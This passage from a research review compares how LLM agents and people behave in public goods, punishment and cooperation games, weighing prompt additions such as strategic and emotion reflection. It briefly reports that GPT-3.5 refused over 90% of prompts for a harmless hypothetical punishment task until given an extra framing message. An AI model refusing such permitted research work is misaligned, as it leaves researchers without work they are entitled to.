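With strategic reflection, the agents reproduced five of the six effects. Their contributions now differed significantly between all three games, in the same order as people's. They fell by 0.54 points a round in the basic game and rose by 0.205 a round with exclusion. The agents failed to reproduce the effect in the gossip game, where people's contributions declined but theirs stayed flat, with a slope of 0.053.

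With emotion reflection, contributions rose in all three games. The agents also gave significantly more with gossip alone than with exclusion, the reverse of what people did. They reproduced three of the six effects, the same number as the Social agents. This tally is crude because it counts a missing difference and a reversed one as equal failures.

Agents with both components behaved much like those with strategic reflection alone. Cross and colleagues conclude that strategic reasoning is the critical addition, though they give no separate figures for the combined agents. The result could also arise because one prompt is more detailed than the other, and GPT-4o may follow the more specific answer when it reads both.

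### Where the improvement came from

Strategic reflection brought the agents closer to human behavior mainly by making them less generous. It lowered the total they gave by 14.8 points in the basic game, 5.2 with gossip and 0.9 with exclusion. The gap between the gossip and exclusion games opened because giving fell more with gossip. With exclusion, the agents ended up slightly further from human behavior than before.

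Agents with strategic reflection still came closest to the human totals overall. Across the three games, their average distance from the human figure was 4.2 points, compared with 7.3 for the Social agents and 8.9 for agents with emotion reflection. So the advantage of strategic reflection does not depend on counting significant effects.

The gaps between the games match less well. Exclusion added 13.1 points to what people gave with gossip alone, but only 5.4 points to what the strategic agents gave. Gossip added 12.3 points to the basic total in people and 17.9 in the agents. This larger effect is odd for agents told to be selfish, because gossip should matter least to a selfish player who can count the rounds. The agents seem to have acted on a general idea that a good reputation is profitable, without working back from the last round to check whether that held in this game.

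A newer study of gossip, *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this depends on the model. Its agents were told to pursue their own long-term interest in a game where players decide whether to give up some of their own payoff to help a partner they will never meet again. When the game had no fixed end, gossip could make helping worthwhile, and DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode went from never helping without gossip to always helping with it. When the game had a known end, the reasoning models (which write out a chain of thought before answering) mostly refused to help even with gossip, while some chat models often helped. GPT-4o is a chat model, so its strong response to gossip over six rounds fits this pattern. A reasoning model with the same strategic prompt might give almost nothing in both the basic and gossip games, and so fail to reproduce the difference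 that GPT-4o's agents showed.

Strategic reflection also made the agents more alike. The standard deviations of their totals ranged from 4.3 to 6.6 points, compared with 14.8 to 16.5 in people. This smaller spread makes the agents' effects look stronger than they are. The gap between the basic game and the game with exclusion was 23.2 points in the strategic agents and 25.4 in people, but the effect size η² (the share of variation that the gap explains) was 0.89 in the agents and 0.66 in people.

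### Were the original components needed?

Cross and colleagues also tested agents without theory of mind, and agents with neither theory of mind nor personas. They report that these agents failed to reproduce key patterns. They take this as confirmation that both components matter, but their own figures are more mixed.

Without theory of mind, the agents gave similar amounts in all three games: 29.63 points in the basic game, 32.73 with gossip and 33.25 with exclusion. But they differed from one another much more than agents with theory of mind did. Their standard deviations were 17.64 in the basic game and 16.12 with gossip, both close to the human values. Theory of mind seems to have made the agents respond to the rules but greatly reduced the variety that the personas supplied.

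When personas were also removed, the totals were 24.51, 31.87 and 32.37. These agents gave more with gossip and with exclusion than in the basic game, and their contributions rose with exclusion. The full Social architecture reproduced the same three effects. By the researchers' own count, adding personas and theory of mind together therefore did not increase the number of effects reproduced in this game.

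Cross and colleagues prefer the simplest architecture that works, so the obvious next step would have been to add only strategic reflection to the bare agents. But they describe no agent with strategic reflection that lacks the two social components, persona and theory of mind. If such an agent also reproduced five effects, the smallest successful architecture for this game would include neither social component.

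### The same additions in the punishment task

The researchers also added strategic reflection and emotion reflection, separately, to the agents from the punishment study. Neither greatly changed the extra trust that choosers placed in punishers, which was 8.35 percentage points with strategic reflection (standard error 2.35) and 10.22 with emotion reflection (standard error 2.46). The difference of 1.87 points has a standard error of about 3.4, so it is too small to distinguish the effects of the two additions on this task.

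In both versions, punishers still returned more money than non-punishers. The difference was 14.04 percentage points with strategic reflection and 12.34 with emotion reflection, up from about 10 without either. Both additions appear to have moved the agents further from the human difference of 8.41 points, but the errors are large enough that this could be due to chance.

Cross and colleagues treat the strategic agents' success on this task as further validation of their architecture. The emotional agents passed too, so the result is weak support for choosing strategy over emotion. The strategic agents had only the short prompt here, with no instruction to be selfish. Nobody has reported how they would do on this task with the longer prompt from the public goods game. An onlooker told to maximise its own earnings might well decide against paying $2 to punish a stranger.

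### A prediction about discussion

After choosing the strategic agents, Cross and colleagues used them to predict the effect of holding an open discussion before each round of the game with exclusion. Feinberg and colleagues had not tested such discussions. With discussion, the agents' average total rose from 35.76 to 38.17 points, and the difference was especially clear in the first round. Cross and colleagues compare this with Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities set their own rules for managing shared resources.

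The first-round difference is the most informative part of the result. The agents then had no earlier rounds to learn from and had not yet faced a vote, so the discussion itself probably made them more generous. In later rounds, discussion could also raise the total by reducing exclusions, even if no participating agent gave more.

The predicted size of the discussion's effect is less useful. Even with discussion, the agents gave less than the 42.89 points that Feinberg and colleagues' participants gave without it. People who already contribute more than 8 points out of 10 when they play can increase their contributions only a little, and agents that start lower cannot show how much of that increase a discussion would produce. No experiment with people has yet tested the prediction.

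### How much five runs can show

The statistical tests treat the 120 agents as independent observations, but only the five runs are independent. Agents in the same run play with one another, read notes about one another and respond to what they see, so one unusually selfish agent can lower the contributions of many others. Feinberg and colleagues analysed their 216 participants in the same way, but they had nine sessions.

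To estimate the effect of this, let ρ be the correlation between agents in the same run in their difference between one game and another. With 24 agents per run, the variance of the average difference is about 1 + 23ρ times as large as the tests assume. With only five runs, a *t* statistic should also exceed about 2.8 to count as significant. The strategic agents' difference between gossip and exclusion (reported *t* = 7.30) would remain significant for any ρ up to about 0.26. The emotional agents' reversed difference (reported *t* = 2.83) would lose significance at a ρ of just 0.002, and the benefit of discussion (reported *t* = 3.52) would lose it once ρ passed about 0.03.

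The reversal may also be due to how missed rounds were scored. Feinberg and colleagues counted a missed round as zero, but Cross and colleagues don't report how they scored missed rounds or how often their agents excluded each other. The emotional agents gave 2.14 points less with exclusion than with gossip, about 6% of their total. If they missed 6% of rounds because of exclusion and those rounds counted as zero, they could have been equally generous in both games when they played. For comparison, people missed 15% of rounds. The same scoring would also make the strategic agents' response to exclusion look smaller than it was.

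The trend tests are also weaker than they look. The test for people accounts for differences between individuals' trends, but the test for the agents fits a line through just six round averages, so a small but steady drift can produce a very strong result. The rise in the emotional agents' basic game has an *F* statistic of 895 because the six averages lie almost exactly on a line. This kind of test cannot show whether five new runs would produce the same slope. The strategic agents' rise with exclusion is also modest, at about one point from the first round to the last.

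Despite these problems, the two additions clearly differ. Strategic reflection lowered contributions in the basic game by more than half, and neither the scoring nor a moderate correlation would explain that drop. The finding that emotion reflection did not improve the match is also fairly safe. There is much less evidence that emotion reflection made agents prefer gossip to exclusion.

### Other wordings and newer models

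Each addition had only one wording in this game. In the conference version of their paper, Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the freedom researchers have in designing prompts by hand may limit how far the results generalise. The best evidence on how much wording matters comes from a different public goods experiment, in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) added single sentences to agents' profiles, with 26 wordings for each idea, and compared the results across four models.

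With no sentence added to their profiles, the agents contributed something in 84.8% of their decisions. Adding a sentence about maximising money, such as "You take the option that leaves you the most credits", lowered that rate by 78.6 percentage points. All 26 wordings lowered it substantially, and the sentence's position in the profile made almost no difference. Sentences about disliking unequal outcomes had almost no effect on the rate on average, but half of the wordings moved it in the opposite direction from what Liu and colleagues had predicted.

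This makes the strategic result more credible, since a different wording would probably also have reduced contributions in the basic game. But the cause of the reduction is unclear, because the strategic prompt both asks the agent to reason about its payoffs and tells it to be selfish. The experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that a selfish goal can have a large effect without any request to reason. To separate the two, Cross and colleagues would need a version that asks about the consequences of each choice but leaves out the word "selfishly".

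The original test is weaker on emotion. Disliking an unequal outcome is closer to a feeling than to a calculation, and if the effect of that dislike can change direction with the wording, one sentence about feelings is a poor basis for judging emotion in general. Other experiments on emotion also give unstable results. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026), random variation in the models' choices left no stable average effect of emotion in a repeated gambling task. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026), emotion changed decisions, but the direction depended heavily on the model and the task. A failure with GPT-4o in one game may not carry over to other models.

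Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the gossip and exclusion experiment on a 2026 model. There is more evidence that agents fail to reduce their contributions as people do, which is the problem strategic reflection was meant to solve. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran public goods games with open models small enough for a single consumer graphics card. Eight of the eleven models with usable results matched people's first-round contributions, but none matched the level that people reach by the end. Teo found that contributions rose by an average of between 0.13 and 0.24 tokens a round at the six model sizes tested, whereas people's fell by an average of 0.91.

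Another experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closest to Feinberg and colleagues' basic game. Its 16 agents changed groups every round and never met the same partner twice, and their contributions stayed near 6 out of 20 credits for all five rounds. The failure to reproduce the human decline therefore extends well beyond GPT-4o, though these experiments do not show whether adding strategic reflection would produce that decline in other models.

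The decline with gossip is still unexplained. None of the agents that Cross and colleagues describe reproduced it. Feinberg and colleagues offer an emotional explanation for it, but the emotion prompt never mentions risk or exploitation, so it did not really test that explanation. A better test would ask each agent, after it reads the notes, how worried it is that its new partners will take advantage of it. If fear of exploitation causes the decline, the more worried agents should give less, and contributions in the gossip game should fall as bad notes accumulate.

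## When payoff reasoning makes agents less like people

Strategic reflection brought Cross and colleagues' GPT-4o agents closer to human behaviour mostly by making them less generous, which helped because they had started out more generous than people. In most of these games, people fall somewhere between cooperating unconditionally and playing the Nash equilibrium, so moving an agent towards equilibrium can make it more or less like people, depending on where it starts. If people contribute half their money, a drop of 40 percentage points brings an agent that contributed 95% to 55%, close to the human level, but takes one that contributed 45% down to 5%.

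### Less cooperation, but often a closer match

The idea that thinking makes players selfish comes from research on people. David Rand and colleagues found that people who decided quickly in a public goods game were more likely to cooperate. They concluded that people give intuitively and that reflection makes them more self-interested, though other researchers dispute this. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) looked for the same pattern in language models.

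GPT-4o played a single round in a group of four, 100 times per condition. It could contribute its whole endowment or keep it, and it contributed in 96% of trials. When it had to break the decision into five or six steps first, that rate fell by about 60%. With 15 steps, the rate was 33%. Asking the model to reconsider its first answer also lowered the rate, by 57.7%.

GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, though, and the five-step example that Li and Shirado describe ends with an instruction to "ensure self-interest". An agent that follows such a list thinks for longer, but it also takes on a selfish goal.

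Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same three companies. In the table, each arrow runs from the ordinary model to the reasoning model, and the human figures are those given earlier for similar games.

| | People | GPT-4o → o1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-V3 → R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game, % contributed | 40–60 | 96 → 20 | 100 → 2 | 23 → 0 |
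| Prisoner's dilemma, % cooperating | 37 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 3 | 3 → 0 |
| Dictator game, % given away | 28 | 50 → 42 | 47 → 30 | 49 → 28 |

The reasoning model cooperated less or gave less in every pair. But if we take 50% as the human figure for the public goods game, it was closer to people in seven of the nine comparisons, though only barely in one. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were so far above the human level that their reasoning counterparts were closer to it even when they fell well below it. Both exceptions involve DeepSeek-V3, which was already below the human level in those two games. The comparison is rough, because the payoffs differ between experiments and people in the public goods game could give part of their money.

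Third-party punishment follows the same pattern. GPT-4o punished in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%, while almost two-thirds of Fehr and Fischbacher's human onlookers punished an unfair division. Li and Shirado treat o1's lower rate as a failure to enforce norms, which is reasonable if the aim is a cooperative AI system. But o1 simulates human onlookers better than GPT-4o does, because its punishment rate is closer to theirs.

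Reasoning sometimes also made choices more varied. GPT-4o split the money equally in 99% of its dictator games, whereas o1 kept everything in 16% of its games. Roughly a third of people keep everything. DeepSeek-R1's average gift was almost exactly the human average, but its gifts varied little, with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points.

In a repeated version, groups of four played ten rounds without knowing how many there would be. All-o1 groups cooperated about 20% of the time and earned 740 points on average, against 3,932 for all-GPT-4o groups. In groups with two of each, cooperation started at 57.5% and ended below 50%. GPT-4o contributed less after playing with partners who kept their money, without being prompted to show impatience or disappointment. Human cooperation also declines partly because some players free ride and others respond to them, but o1, unlike a human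 free rider, gave more as the game went on.

### A game in which people cooperate almost fully

How much agents must cooperate to match people also depends on the rules of the game. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) adapted a human experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach in which players choose between two groups each round. Both groups play a public goods game, but only one lets its members reward or punish each other afterwards. Each token a player spends on rewarding someone gives that person one token, and each token spent on punishment takes away three.

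Seven agents played for 15 rounds, each with 20 tokens per round to contribute or keep. The prompts described the rules and the history but gave the agents no goal. The table shows the average contribution, the number of punishments per reward, and the share of free riders (agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer).

| | Contribution (of 20) | Punishments per reward | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|
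| People | 18.3 | 1.66 | close to 0% by the end |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 | 69% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 0.08 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 0.22 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 0.88 | 30% |

People end up close to full cooperation here, so the reasoning models' lower contributions put them further from human behaviour. The agents' explanations fit their choices. Agents in groups where cooperation collapsed cited the Nash equilibrium 32 percentage points more often than agents in increasingly cooperative groups, who gave cooperative arguments 63 points more often.

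But o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort settings. This is weak evidence because the high setting had only one run, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that more reasoning always makes a model more selfish.

People and agents also enforced cooperation differently. People punished more often than they rewarded. Every model did the opposite, and most of the ordinary models hardly punished at all. A reward moves one token from giver to receiver, so two agents who reward each other end up where they began, whereas punishment makes free riding less profitable. Most of the reasoning models were somewhat closer to people on this measure than most of the ordinary ones, despite contributing less.

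Llama 3.3 70B matched the human average, but its agents chose the group with sanctions more than 99% of the time over the whole game, while many human players avoided that group at first and moved to it later. The human figure of 92.9% covers only the final rounds.

### How models differ before anything is added

Whether an agent needs a push towards self-interest depends on the model. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over time, the rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while the rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A prompt that corrects for too much generosity in one generation could therefore make the next generation less like people.

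These rates can't be compared directly with a human average, because they pool ten games and many opponents, some of which always defect. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer comparison, using data that another team had collected from more than 500 people at a games festival in Barcelona. Mutual cooperation always earned 10 points and mutual defection 5, but the payoffs for cooperating or defecting alone varied. The resulting 121 games ranged from prisoner's dilemmas to harmony games, where cooperating is the best choice whatever the other player does.

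The researchers gave three small open models the same games, 20 times each, without personas. They then calculated how well each model's cooperation rates across the games followed people's rates and those predicted by the Nash equilibrium.

| | Average cooperation | Correlation with people | Correlation with equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | – | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 0.89 | 0.77 |
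| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The averages for Llama and Qwen are both 8 or 9 points from the human figure, but Llama varied its cooperation across the games much as people did, while Qwen stayed close to equilibrium.

That closeness does not prove that Qwen worked out the equilibrium. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far players' action frequencies are from the nearest equilibrium, and includes the caveat that players with frequencies close to equilibrium can still play in ways an opponent could exploit from round to round.

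Llama's choices matched people's only after Cera Palatsi and colleagues added reasoning. When the model had to answer with a single letter, its choices looked almost random. The human pattern began to emerge when they asked for a longer answer and guided the model through the payoffs, and it was clearest when a second model discarded answers that contained logical errors. Reasoning about payoffs made this agent more like people, probably because it replaced noise with a response to the game. Discarding errors is a little odd in a simulation of human behaviour, since people make mistakes too.

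### Recalling a level instead of working it out

Teo suggests that agents fail to change their play during a game because their training has linked that type of game to a particular depth of reasoning. On this account, a model retrieves that depth and keeps to it, rather than working out how deeply to reason about the players it faces.

There is a hint of this in the guessing game. The largest model tested, with 32 billion parameters, guessed 44.44 at every temperature with almost no variation. Taking two-thirds of the maximum, 100, and then two-thirds of the result gives that number. The guess looks more like a remembered answer than an estimate of what other people will do.

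In the public goods game, contributions fell by at most 0.63 tokens a round under any combination of settings, compared with 0.91 for humans. The few declines came from one small model under competitive wording. Changing how the game ended had more effect. The 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game might continue after each round than when it had a fixed end. But at all but one temperature, it still contributed its usual amount when the prompt announced the last round.

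Teo also told agents what the others would contribute on average and asked for their best response. The larger the model, the more its contribution rose with the others' average. At 32 billion parameters, each extra token in that average raised the agent's contribution by about 0.5 to 0.7 tokens, similar to the increase seen in human conditional cooperators. Teo takes this to mean that the model can respond as people do but fails to do so from round to round.

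The flat contributions could have another explanation. Suppose each agent gives 4 tokens plus 0.6 times what it expects the others to give. A group of identical agents settles at 10 tokens, because 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 10, and stays there even if every agent updates its expectations each round. If the agents start below 10, their contributions rise. Contributions in human groups decline partly because the groups include free riders and people who give slightly less than they expect to receive. The lack of last-round defection is therefore better evidence for Teo's claim than the flat contributions.

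Stronger models often react to the last round. Affonso found that Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in the ninth round of ten and never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. People usually cooperate 10% to 20% of the time by then, so Gemini cooperated less than people do and Claude cooperated more. Gemini's play also fell short of full backward induction, which would have ended cooperation much earlier.

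A game with changing stakes makes a harder test. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, gave six agents 40 units each and had them play ten rounds. In every round, an agent could put nothing, 2 units or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reaches 120, all players keep what they have left. If it doesn't, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with a known probability *p*. An equal share of the target costs 20 units and leaves 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average. Paying is therefore better for the group, on average, only when

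$$20 > 40(1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Human groups in the original experiment reached the target in half their games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%. Huynh and colleagues tested five models that companies might use to run many agents cheaply. GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3-235B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite each paid roughly an equal share at every positive risk, while Grok 4.20 paid far more than it needed to. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna still paid at zero risk, when there was nothing to protect.

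In calls separate from the game, the researchers asked the models whether paying an equal share throughout or paying nothing would earn more on average. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and adjusted their answers to the risk, but their contributions in the game barely changed. The main problem was therefore not a lack of knowledge about the payoffs. A strategic component would have put the models' answers into the game prompts, but the researchers did not. The result leaves open whether such a component would change the agents' play, and it gives a good reason to try one.

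### Reasoning about the other player

Payoff reasoning can favour giving more. In the ultimatum game, a selfish proposer who expects people to reject low offers has a reason to offer more, so thinking about the responder can raise offers towards the human level.

Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, ran 2,700 simulations of this game. They made agents greedy, fair or selfless, and had them use either step-by-step reasoning or theory of mind at different depths. At one depth, an agent thinks about what the other player believes, and at the next, about what the other player believes about the agent. Theory of mind brought choices closer to human norms and made them more consistent. Agents using theory of mind also did better than reasoning models such as o3-mini.

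Proposers and responders benefited from different depths, so no single depth was best. Agents nearly always chose strategies that fitted their assigned outlook, and doing so improved the match in almost every role. However, the outcomes for greedy and selfless agents still fell short of the norms for their type.

Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners*, tested whether a richer architecture makes reasoning more human by comparing 25 agent designs in a two-player guessing game. The guess closer to two-thirds of the average wins, and with two players that is always the lower one. If one player says 40 and the other 50, two-thirds of the average is 30, and 40 is closer. Zero is therefore the best choice, but only 12% of the students and 38% of the experts in the human data chose it.

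The simplest language-model agents named a number. More elaborate ones had a role or a biography, answered March and Olsen's three questions about appropriate behaviour, or predicted the opponent's guess in a separate step before choosing. With all of these additions, Claude Haiku 3.5 came within 0.02 of the average human level of reasoning. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the more capable model, behaved less like people as the agent's design became more elaborate.

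In a regression across the language-model designs, Trencsenyi and colleagues found no significant effect of the separate prediction step, so Haiku's success is not strong evidence for a component that reasons about the opponent. The choice of model, the character description and the three questions all had significant effects, and an architecture tuned on Haiku would have been the wrong one for Sonnet.

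### A selfish goal or a habit of reasoning

Cross and colleagues' strategic prompt both asked for reasoning and set a selfish goal. Other experiments give some idea of the effect each has alone.

Affonso tested two models with reasoning switched on and off, which isolates its effect better than comparing separately trained models, and cooperation hardly changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without its thinking mode and 39.3% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% and 26.5% of the time. Thinking did improve both models' strategic depth in other games. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated slightly more than DeepSeek-V3, the reverse of what Li and Shirado found, but those two models were trained separately. With thinking off, models could still write out reasons in their visible answers, so the on-off test compares more reasoning with less rather than with none.

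Changing the goal had a much larger effect. When Huynh and colleagues removed the moral language from their prompt, most models still paid at zero risk. When the researchers then added that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff", the average zero-risk payment fell from 18.0 units to 0.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 19.9 to 1.4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and from 18.1 to 4.8 for Qwen3-235B. Grok 4.20's payments barely changed. Liu and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, since their sentences about maximising money greatly reduced contributions without asking for any reasoning.

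The selfish goal made GPT-5.6 Luna behave more like people, whose contributions also rose with the risk. It paid 7.7 units at a risk of 10% and 20.1 at a risk of 90%. Claude and Gemini still paid about 20 at both levels. Qwen's groups had almost never reached the target even without the goal, and with it they paid even less, only 10.1 units each at the higher risk.

Newer reasoning models also cooperate when cooperation serves their interests. de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, tested models in a harmony game, where cooperating is also the self-interested choice. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 always cooperated, while older, non-reasoning models did so only about 60% of the time. Even with reduced thinking, the newer models did better than the old ones. Some of the improvement may come from training rather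 than from reasoning at the moment of choice, but the researchers warn that their comparison can't separate the two.

In a 20-round prisoner's dilemma, the same three models cooperated between 52% and 57% of the time overall, but their behaviour depended heavily on the partner. They cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with exploitative ones. The partner's strategy explained far more of the models' behaviour than of people's in an earlier version of the experiment. Against generous partners, GPT-5.2 always defected in the last round and Claude always cooperated.

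"Long-term" may matter as much as "earnings". When the end of a game is uncertain, cooperating now can lead others to cooperate later. The all-o1 groups played such a game and earned less than a fifth of what the GPT-4o groups did, so a question about long-term earnings might well have made them more cooperative. To separate these effects, an experimenter would have to vary the goal, the time horizon and the amount of reasoning independently, using one model and a game with human data.

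Hiding the payoffs would help too. People often cooperate without knowing what they stand to gain, as when they help a new colleague, but all of these experiments gave agents the payoffs or the rules for working them out. An experimenter could show each agent only what the others did and what it received itself. If asking about earnings still reduced contributions before an agent had received anything, the cause could not be a calculation from the payoffs. It would more likely be the wording of the question or a learned response to such games.

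## Asking the agent how it feels before it chooses

Cross and colleagues had agents reflect on their emotions in words, but this did not make them behave more like people in the public goods game. In a simpler component, the agent rates its feeling with two numbers, valence (how pleasant it is) and arousal (how intense it is). *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested this component in third-party punishment, where it has a better chance of working because the obvious response to anger at an unfair player is to punish them.

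The study compared 1,159 adults with 4,068 agents. The agents ran on two ordinary models, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

### Sixty decisions about other people's money

In each trial, one player divides 30 points with a second player, who has to accept. The split is either equal or favours the first player, by anything from 16:14 to 20:10. The participant is an onlooker with 10 points who can punish the first player by reducing their earnings to zero. Punishing uses up between 0 and 9 of the participant's points and gives the second player nothing. The six splits and ten possible deductions make 60 trials, each with new players.

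Participants rated their valence and arousal from −100 to 100 after seeing the split and again after choosing. People clicked on a grid, while agents wrote the numbers.

In the main experiment, 1,017 people first filled in questionnaires on traits such as emotional reactivity and sensitivity to injustice. Liu and colleagues then built four agents for each person, one per model, and gave each agent a persona that listed the person's age, gender and scores.

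The stakes were tiny for people, who earned 0.01 yuan per point. The agents' prompt gave the same numbers in dollars, so an agent that took the prompt literally would lose far more money by punishing.

### Punishment at the slightest unfairness

Unfair splits produced much more negative ratings in agents than in people. The average valence was about −4 in people, −22 in DeepSeek-V3, −30 in o3-mini, −44 in GPT-3.5 and −52 in DeepSeek-R1. Equal splits produced positive ratings in people and in every model except GPT-3.5, which averaged −35.

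The agents also punished far more often than people did. People punished in 35% of trials, o3-mini in 68%, DeepSeek-R1 in 79%, DeepSeek-V3 in 82% and GPT-3.5 in 86%. Ten of the 60 trials had an equal split, so an agent that punished every unfair split and no equal one would punish in 83% of trials. DeepSeek-V3 followed this rule almost exactly. The table shows the percentage who punished, calculated from the study's regression estimates.

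| | 15:15, free | 16:14, free | 16:14, costs 9 | 20:10, free | 20:10, costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 39 | 9 | 84 | 32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 42 | 70 | 89 | 99 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 99 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| o3-mini | 1 | 99 | 35 | 100 | 82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13 | 98 | 85 | 99 | 90 |

When punishment was free, people punished more as the split became more unequal. DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini went from almost never punishing to almost always punishing as soon as the first player took one extra point. The prompt may partly explain this jump, because agents read in it that 15:15 may indicate a fair distribution and that "Other allocations are not absolutely fair". People received similar instructions and still responded gradually, but a model that follows its prompt closely could easily treat the quoted sentence as a rule.

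The personas produced nearly all the variation between agents. The standard deviation of individual punishment rates was 21 percentage points in people and 18 in o3-mini, a much closer match than most experiments achieve. Without the personas, o3-mini's standard deviation fell to 3 points, while DeepSeek-V3's was only 3 points even with them.

### How much the price mattered

Liu and colleagues conclude that cost affected the models' decisions less than people's. The difference is clearest for the most unequal split, where raising the cost of punishing from 0 to 9 points cut people's punishment rate from 84% to 32%, but DeepSeek-V3 punished every time at either cost.

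GPT-3.5 punished more when punishment was expensive. It had refused over 90% of the original prompts, so the researchers gave it an extra message describing the task as hypothetical, with "no real consequences". That message could explain why the cost didn't deter GPT-3.5, but not why it punished more when the cost was higher.

The conclusion fits the reasoning models less well. For the 16:14 split, the higher price cut o3-mini's punishment rate by 64 percentage points, about twice the drop in people. DeepSeek-R1's rate fell only from 98% to 85%, but that reduces the odds of punishing by roughly the same factor as people's drop from 39% to 9%. In the study's main regression, which works with odds, both reasoning models responded to cost slightly more strongly than people did. They still punished far too often at high prices, mostly because their rates started so close to 100%.

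The researchers also trained a classifier to predict each choice from the unfairness of the split, the cost, and the valence and arousal ratings. They then used a method called SHAP to divide the credit for its predictions among the four inputs. In people, unfairness received 34% of the credit, cost 31% and valence 21%. In o3-mini, valence received 43% and cost 27%. In DeepSeek-R1, valence received 41% and cost 21%. These shares are the basis for the paper's claim that models put emotion before cost.

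For o3-mini, that ranking depends on the personas. Without them, cost received 44% of the credit and valence 27%. The personas included scores for emotional reactivity and justice sensitivity, which specified how strongly the character should react. It is therefore not surprising that feelings predicted the model's choices better with the personas than without them.

### What happens when nobody asks

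Ratings and choices were more closely linked in most of the models than in people. Among unfair splits, with cost held constant, the correlation between valence and punishment was −0.73 in o3-mini, −0.62 in DeepSeek-R1 and −0.44 in DeepSeek-V3, against −0.19 in people and −0.10 in GPT-3.5. A negative correlation means worse feelings went with more punishment. But a persona with a high score for justice sensitivity gives a model a reason both to report anger and to punish, so the correlation alone does not show that the feeling affected the choice.

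Every agent played the 60 trials both with and without the questions about feelings, to test whether the questions changed its choices. Seventy-six people also played five trials without ratings, then ten with them, then five more without.

Asking about feelings raised punishment in people and in all four models. In people, it roughly doubled the odds of punishing (the regression coefficient was 0.67 on a log-odds scale, and $e^{0.67} \approx 1.95$). The effect was about the same in o3-mini and larger in the other three models. In a separate regression on the agents alone, the estimated chance of punishing at an average split and price rose from 68% to 86% for a typical o3-mini agent, from 67% to 96% for DeepSeek-R1, from 62% to nearly 100% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 19% to 92% for GPT-3.5.

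People in the main experiment, who all rated their feelings, punished about 30% of the time when the split and the price of punishing were similar. Three of the four models already punished more than that without the questions, and the questions widened the gap. GPT-3.5 went from somewhat below the human level to far above it.

Asking about feelings also made agents less sensitive to cost. In DeepSeek-R1, the effect of each extra point of cost on the log odds of punishing shrank by more than half. So part of the cost insensitivity in the main experiment probably came from the questions.

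The comparison between agents and people is less certain than the result for each group, because the two groups responded to different degrees of unfairness. The people in this test saw splits that gave the second player between 0.3 and 0.7 yuan out of 3, while the agents' most unequal split gave that player a third. We therefore can't be sure that the questions affect three of the models more than they affect people.

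Human participants punished more when the ratings began, and after the ratings stopped they still punished more than at the start. Liu and colleagues interpret this lasting increase as emotion carrying over. People might instead become more punitive as a session goes on, whether or not anyone asks how they feel.

A separate group of 66 people helps with that problem. They went through the same stages but solved simple sums instead of rating their feelings, clicking the answers on the same kind of grid. Their punishment did not change significantly, so neither practice nor clicking on a grid seems to explain the rise. In a direct comparison, people who rated their feelings punished more than people who did sums, though the difference was small (0.19 standard deviations). The test treats each person's ten choices as if they came from ten different people, which makes the result look more certain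 than it is.

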